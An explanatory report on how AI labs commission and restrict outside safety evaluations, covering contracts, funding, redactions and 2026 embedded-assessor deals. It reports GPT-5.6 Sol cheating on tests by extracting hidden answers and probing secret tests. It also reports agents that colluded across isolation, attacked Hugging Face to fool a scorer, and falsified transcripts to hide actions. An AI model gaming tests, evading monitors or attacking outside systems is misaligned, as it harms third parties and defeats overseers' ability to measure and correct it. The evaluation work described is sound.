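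Three models are too few to show what is typical, and two of them are small open models rather than frontier ones. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, had a much larger sample of about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that:

- 96.5% of the model and benchmark combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
- The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for.
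- Only one party, either the developer or outsiders, had reported results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

In 180 cases where both developers and outside evaluators had reported a result, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators supplied 16.6% on average. This is evidence against the idea that outside evaluators are the main source of poor reporting, although they also left out most of the settings.

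These figures cover public benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and they depend on what the researchers' database includes. For tests in which models act over many steps, two of the required fields were empty in every case, perhaps partly because the database's sources don't collect them. The disagreement between organisations is harder to explain by gaps in the database, and it is good evidence that a single reported score can depend heavily on who ran the test and how.

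### One model and three time horizons

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026, shows how much can depend on a single item, the scoring rule.

METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

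GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring such attempts.

| Rule for cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What someone who saw only this figure might believe |
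|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It can do nearly two weeks of human work, half the time |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | It can do nearly seven weeks of human work, half the time |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring what a model achieves within the rules. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate ability, because it gives the model credit for programming work it didn't do.

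Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate is nearly useless by itself.

The confidence intervals don't account for the choice of rule either. The interval for the first rule ends at 40 hours, well below the estimates from the other two, because it covers only the uncertainty under that rule. A company could publish "11.3 hours (95% CI: 5–40)", with the model version and the number of tasks, and still leave out the most important fact about the result, which is the rule used to produce it.

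METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading models. This is a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but the outside evaluation's conclusion therefore rested partly on OpenAI's own numbers, and it appeared in a post that needed OpenAI's approval.

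The cheating rate also needs to be reported with the test setup. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of any public model it had tested with the ReAct harness. It believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called it the "highest rate of cheating ever recorded" among publicly tested models, a broader claim than METR's.

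Cheating had changed a METR result before. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed its apparent successes. The scoring rule made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

### Marking a virology test and a hacking test

The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used an early variant in its April 2025 report on o3. Using the marks from Reed and colleagues, the published detail looks like this:

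| Item | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Multiple choice with one correct option, without explaining how this affected difficulty |
| Result | 59% for o3 and 59% for the earlier o1 |
| Human baseline | Included |
| Uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval |
| Sample question | None |
| Elicitation | Incomplete |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Not stated |

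These details support the conclusion that o3 did no better than o1 on this version of the test. But o3 might still have been better at virology, because both models might have reached the highest score the questions allowed. SecureBio later tested both on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio hadn't published that method when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide an improvement, as it did when it explained its changes to another biology test in the same report.

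In Irregular's hacking test, reported in OpenAI's September 2026 system card, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The rough 95% intervals for their success rates are 32–44% for Astra and 10–20% for Sol. The gap is much too large to be luck, so the card supports the conclusion that Astra is considerably better at these challenges, provided that both models had the same tools and budget.

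But the card omits Irregular's computing budget, which OpenAI's own playbook lists among the details reports should include. Without knowing the budget, readers can't assume that Irregular's results show the most Astra could do.

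## What may outside testers publish, and who pays them?

Irregular could reveal its own computing budget for the Astra test if it were free to, but testers who work on an unreleased model normally sign an agreement that restricts what they can publish. What readers can learn from a tester's own website therefore often depends on what the AI company permits.

It helps to ask separately whether the tester may publish, whether the company may edit the text, and whether the public would find out about any edits. A company might require a tester to cut a paragraph before publishing a report, and readers might see no sign of the cut.

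### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers in an appendix to its post on external testing. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", so a particular tester's contract may differ. They seem to come from at least two agreements, because two excerpts use "Supplier" for the tester and the third refers to a "Researcher".

Under the first excerpt, a supplier may use its own work for research, academic publication and education on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, it can't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the supplier must submit the work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it.

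The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's non-public models and their outputs, along with anything the supplier creates or discovers by using those models. For example, if a tester finds that an unreleased model can plan a dangerous virus experiment, that finding is OpenAI's confidential information, even though the tester designed and ran the test.

Whether a model counts as non-public depends on when the tester proposes to publish. Results for the launch version leave this category once the public can use the model, though the supplier still needs written approval to publish them. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", and the public normally never gets the early checkpoints or the helpful-only version. Helpful-only versions are often best for measuring dangerous abilities, so some of the results that matter most for safety may stay confidential longest.

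The second excerpt treats as confidential the information about OpenAI that the supplier receives through its work, the work itself, and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". Standard exceptions cover information that is already public, that the supplier already had, or that it rightfully got from someone else.

Before OpenAI published the approval clause, a tester would have needed its permission to warn readers about it, because the terms are confidential. Publishing the clause partly fixed this, since information that becomes public through no fault of the tester is no longer confidential. Testers can now cite the published clause, though their fees and deadlines presumably remain secret.

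The third excerpt, for researchers, is looser. Researchers must keep information confidential for two years after its disclosure, and trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. They can publish noncommercial work sooner if OpenAI approves it in writing, or if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They may also use information they can show they developed independently. If a court orders them to disclose something, they may comply, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

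Two years is a long time in this field. Someone who learned something confidential about GPT-5 just before its release in August 2025 might have to wait until the summer of 2027 to disclose it, well after OpenAI released Astra. The exception for trade secrets could also cover much of what a tester learns, because a company can plausibly claim its training methods and safeguard designs as trade secrets. The published supplier clauses have no time limit.

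OpenAI says it reviews publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". Those are reasonable checks, but the published clauses don't limit OpenAI to them, so it could apparently refuse approval because a result was embarrassing. It may never have done this, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports after its review. Still, OpenAI could change how it uses this power without changing the contracts. Stelling and colleagues checked 12 companies' safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, for a promise not to suppress evaluators' reports and found none.

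### How evaluators disclose the limits

METR began its report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a "note on independence", explaining that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers are an obvious choice to check for leaked secrets, but it's less clear why a review limited to confidentiality and accuracy would need communications staff, who usually look after a company's reputation.

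In a footnote, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI was reviewing for confidential information and intellectual property, not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR said it hadn't changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or made any other change it considered problematic. It was free to publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on information that had become public.

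But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR based its main conclusion partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion if any of the scores were still confidential.

METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It also said that it was "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and that evaluators can experiment more easily without a formal oversight relationship. This arrangement seems fair for an early experiment, and METR's openness lets readers decide how much weight to give the result. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, and without it readers would have seen neither the conclusions nor the warning in the footnote.

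METR was also fairly open about its earlier evaluation of GPT-5. In a forum comment, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what it had redacted:

- further details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1.

Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers cannot verify this, but such a list is much more informative than a statement that OpenAI reviewed the text, and it reveals no secrets.

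METR arranged a more independent process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with several participating companies. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

Even so, METR acknowledges that some "interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims were removed from the report without an explicit note in the text, so readers couldn't tell that METR had once offered more support for those claims.

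METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the process. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and offered participants a "silent exit option". The name suggests that a company could withdraw without the public hearing about it. If so, the companies with the worst results had the most reason to withdraw, and the published findings could make the industry look safer than it is.

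An evaluator can also tell readers which of its conclusions they can't check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, METR tried to indicate each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

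SecureBio takes a more standardised approach by answering AEF-1's list of questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. A fixed list makes it easier to spot omissions and compare evaluators. In its disclosure for Astra, SecureBio reported that it had a short testing period and had reduced the scope of its assessment, according to NPR. METR's footnote is less systematic, but it explains unusually clearly what OpenAI could have done to METR's conclusions.

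Evaluators also keep some information confidential. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR explains that it sorts information, including its funding and its relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". Companies would be unwise to share unreleased models with an evaluator that had no such system, but the system means that METR, as well as the companies, decides how much the public learns about their dealings.

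### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

Three companies answered the summer 2025 round of the Future of Life Institute's survey: OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies took part in the round published that December. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI was not among them, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

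All the answers are self-reported, and outsiders can rarely see the contracts that would confirm them. The table shows the clearest answers about publication.

| Company and survey | May testers publish their own findings? | What does the company publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI, 2025 | Yes, without approval after release or following company review | An independent report without redactions, or a report after review |
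| OpenAI, 2025 | Without approval if they independently test the released model; after review if they write about pre-release tests | Excerpts agreed with the tester, or OpenAI's own summary |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Same as in 2025 | Same as in 2025, but some findings stay internal |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | It selected no option that allows this | Its own summary |

Zhipu AI reported the most generous terms, but its answer is the least convincing. It said only that it intended to share its model with outside organisations, and it preferred not to name them, so nobody could ask a tester whether the terms were real. In the 2026 survey, the company said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. xAI gave the same answer in 2025.

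OpenAI's first option lets testers publish their independent evaluations of the released model. This isn't much of a concession, because any capable customer could do the same evaluations. OpenAI requires approval to publish pre-release results, which can influence the launch.

OpenAI also has the "final say" over what goes into its system cards. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it shows evaluators its planned summaries before release so they can confirm the facts. The Astra card leaves unclear whether Apollo Research and UK AISI had a chance to correct the passages about their work, but they did if OpenAI followed this practice. OpenAI added that some evaluators, including the government institutes, sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private, so a missing report is not always the company's decision.

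Google DeepMind's answer, which concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes less freedom for outside testers to publish. The company said it publishes "high level summaries" and has the final say over them. It reported no arrangement under which testers could publish, though this doesn't prove that its contracts forbid it. Besides OpenAI, only one respondent said that testers could publish after a company review.

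The survey also covered the longest period of continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. OpenAI reported more than two weeks in both 2025 and 2026, and Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks. These figures don't show how much access testers typically get, because a company can report a long period even if only one evaluator had it. Apollo and SecureBio, for example, had only a few days with Astra, which OpenAI released after the 2026 survey. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. That leaves little time to test a model or dispute redactions.

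### Fees, credits and free access

OpenAI says it offers all its outside testers compensation, and that some decline it. Compensation can be a fee, free or subsidised API credits for using its models, or both. OpenAI promises that no payment is "ever contingent on the results", and Google DeepMind says much the same about its own.

This promise rules out the most blatant abuse, a bonus for a favourable finding. But a tester may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh, even if the company puts nothing in writing. The contract excerpts OpenAI published don't include a payment clause, so readers can't check how the promise appears in the agreements.

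In its 2026 survey answers, OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependency. It listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio only as having no governance ties. This suggests that these three have had some financial relationship with OpenAI beyond the free credits it gives all its testers as needed, but OpenAI didn't describe any such relationship or give amounts.

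The survey defined an independent tester as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. By that definition, three of the six organisations on OpenAI's list might not count as independent, though OpenAI disclosed enough for readers to notice this.

There are good reasons to let companies pay testers. Evaluation takes skilled people a lot of time, and a ban on fees would restrict the work to organisations with public funding or donors. Paid testers can also be critical, as Apollo's and SecureBio's caveats about their Astra tests show.

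According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its funders include UK AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Grants can also create obligations, but these funders don't sell the models that METR tests.

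AI companies give METR "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several companies provide free access for METR's research even when it isn't running a specific evaluation.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that neither it nor its testers regard API credits as a financial incentive, because testers mainly use them for the evaluations. This is fair for credits used up during a test, because the tester makes no financial gain from them. Free access for other research is a bigger benefit, because the tester would otherwise have to pay for it or do less research.

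METR has been more willing to admit that such benefits matter. In a report quoted by NPR, it said that free computing and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has since set up a conflict of interest policy.

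Access to a model can be harder to replace than funding. An evaluator that loses a grant can apply to another foundation, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model. An evaluator that rejects the company's terms can still test the public version, but by then its findings can no longer affect the decision to release the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

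METR's own conduct supports this view. It took no fee for its Frontier Risk Report, but it challenged fewer redactions than it might have because it needed the companies' cooperation.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It isn't a safety evaluation, but its history shows what can happen when a contract keeps a funder's identity secret. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced the benchmark in November 2024. On December 20 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored 25.2% on it, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

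The public learned of OpenAI's involvement that same day, when Epoch AI updated its paper to thank the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI didn't say in the acknowledgement that OpenAI had paid for the problems or could see them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict rules against leaks, such as not discussing the problems by email. Most apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

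Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that Epoch AI's contract had "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the problems. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. It had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not systematically, and it hadn't named the company.

The contract explains only part of this secrecy. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said it needed OpenAI's permission to make the company's involvement public. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement, so OpenAI was responsible for the delay in naming the sponsor. But Epoch AI also said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so it could have told all of them.

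OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising when it published its clarification. That set was meant to let Epoch AI test models on problems whose solutions no AI developer had seen. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January that the organisation hadn't yet independently verified OpenAI's score for o3, though he personally believed it was legitimate.

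Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people wanted the promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because it would be hard to check. Others worried more that OpenAI could, without breaking the promise, repeatedly test experimental models on the problems and keep whatever changes raised the score, an advantage its competitors wouldn't have. Nobody showed that OpenAI had done this, but readers who knew about its access could have considered the possibility when o3's score came out.

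Epoch AI was free to test any model on the benchmark and publish the results, but it was restricted from disclosing who had paid for the test and who could see the answers. People needed that information to interpret the score.

Epoch AI promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access agreements proactively, and to tell contributors about industry funding before they took part. Its *Funders* page now lists the donor, date and amount for donations of $70,000 or more, and sometimes the purpose. The earlier dispute over FrontierMath had left the size of OpenAI's payment unclear. When someone asked about it on LessWrong, a commenter roughly estimated that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

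## What did the 2026 agreements for assessors inside the companies reveal?

Epoch AI's contract had stopped it from naming its funder, so nobody outside could judge the arrangement. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and describe the terms publicly. OpenAI did so first, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

### Six days inside OpenAI

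Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed the scope with OpenAI on July 29 and planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They reported on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

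The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

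The extra days mattered a lot. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project until the third visit, when they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. A report written after two days would probably have contained this mistake.

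Even six days weren't enough to read everything, because a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents and spot-checked their output, which ran to well over a thousand pages. METR warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and had probably made errors that nobody caught. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and other copies of that model had used the message board during the incident. That's awkward for an independent investigation, though three people could hardly have read all the transcripts themselves.

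The agreement covered seven questions. Six were about the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the attack. The team didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It also didn't examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. That omission looked more important in November, when California's attorney general sued OpenAI and alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reported.

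The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and they had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts to experiment with hiding their actions.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free API credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, which it had agreed at the outset to let METR describe. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase.

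The report also opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This is more useful than a general notice that the company reviewed the text. But METR admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its drafting and redaction decisions.

### The promises of September 12

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

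Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said such access would let embedded evaluators watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which testing a finished model can't show.

Evaluators had their own reasons for wanting this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. This argument is convincing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test at the time.

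In October, METR proposed an alignment assessment that would broadly survey misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. The survey would cover the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to study internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example.

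### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

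Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

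OpenAI gave a different account on October 9, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It didn't say what the three had done, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

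Nobody outside can tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a serious reason that it legally can't discuss, but Balesni publicly invited the company to put any specific concerns to the three in writing. Both sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders was involved. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal early on that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

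This matters for embedded assessments because assessors learn a lot from employees, who may say less if they think they could lose their jobs over a conversation. The letter made a modest request, asking OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI if its complaint was that the researchers had ignored its policies.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR, but OpenAI didn't end the relationship. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had said in its October 9 statement that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it announced four of them on November 16.

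### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic had moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

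Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, and it doesn't limit METR's team to a list of approved interviewees. METR can write about the company's incidents and practices as well as its models, so it can examine whether Anthropic follows its own policies.

Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic has cut too much, without revealing what was removed, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains.

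The team doesn't normally see the architecture details either, because METR's staff may work with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. It also keeps the team's work separate from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they leave the six with fewer colleagues to consult.

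Six people may be too few for the job. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for the state, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

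Anthropic's evaluators work under very different terms. The company has three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the top. SecureBio, which carries out narrower reviews, is at the bottom and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle see more than SecureBio does, and they and METR can publish without approval. A reader told only that Anthropic "works with METR and SecureBio" would not know that their publication rights differ.

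The third evaluator Anthropic named is the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts free use of models but no fees, so it meets the financial part more easily than Accenture. Accenture may have enough other clients not to depend on Anthropic, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* compare private AI auditors with accounting firms, which have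 had conflicts of interest, and want the state to regulate instead.

METR published two more assessments of Anthropic that autumn, one on the misalignment section of the company's August risk report (October 20) and one on the automated research section (November 5). METR describes both as external reviews, and it had been doing similar work since October 2025, so the assessments are weak evidence of what the embedded team can achieve.

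### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's four assessors work on separate questions. The table sets out the terms that the parties announced, with Anthropic's agreement with METR for comparison.

| Assessor | Question and duration | Access to models and data | Access to staff | Publication and redaction | Ties to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls; six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI pre-approves interviewees; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Earlier joint research |
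| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the first phase covers only that run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from the run | Not on OpenAI's list of what METR will receive | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | No payment, but accepts free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations; six weeks on site | Selected models, the evaluations, their results and safety documents | OpenAI pre-approves researchers | Can publish, but not results about models used only inside OpenAI | Has its own published independence policy |
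| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training; publishes as the work progresses | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings, subject to redaction | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices; six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information | No veto; redactions only in categories fixed in advance | No payment, but accepts free use of models |

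Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a broader METR study of its monitoring, but they hadn't settled the study's scope by November 16.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI debug training runs, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. Thezvi also says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's interest.

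### What Apollo may say

Apollo published the most detailed account of its terms. It will assess four claims about subversion, its term for a model working against its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors:

- Training didn't encourage subversion.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

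Apollo needs evidence to assess each claim, but OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Apollo's two reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should be able to see when a refusal leaves a claim untested.

Apollo can then talk to employees on an approved list. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. An employee who wanted to warn Apollo about a problem privately would therefore risk the company finding out.

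When Apollo Research drafts a report, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. For example, it might write that it found one attempt at subversion but can't describe the logs that proved it. Readers would have to trust Apollo about the logs, but they would know that evidence was missing.

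The rules are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. It can publish such information only if it can establish the finding independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for records of the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If there were no records and OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish that OpenAI had refused an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions, but apparently could not publish what the engineer had said.

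This rule has a fair reason behind it, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But it gives OpenAI a lot of control over findings that depend on testimony alone. The right to report a refusal is a useful check, because a report that listed five refused attestations would embarrass the company even if readers never learned what they were about.

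These terms are better than those in the supplier contracts OpenAI published in 2025, but weaker than METR's terms at Anthropic.

### The promise and the arrangement

Critics compared these agreements with Altman's promise as soon as OpenAI announced them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said interviews matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

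The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's part "extremely narrow". OpenAI more or less conceded this in a footnote describing the scope as "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. thezvi added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most serious gap, because outsiders can run many tests on a released model but can't see whether a company obeys its own rules.

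Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams as well as the staff they interview. The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

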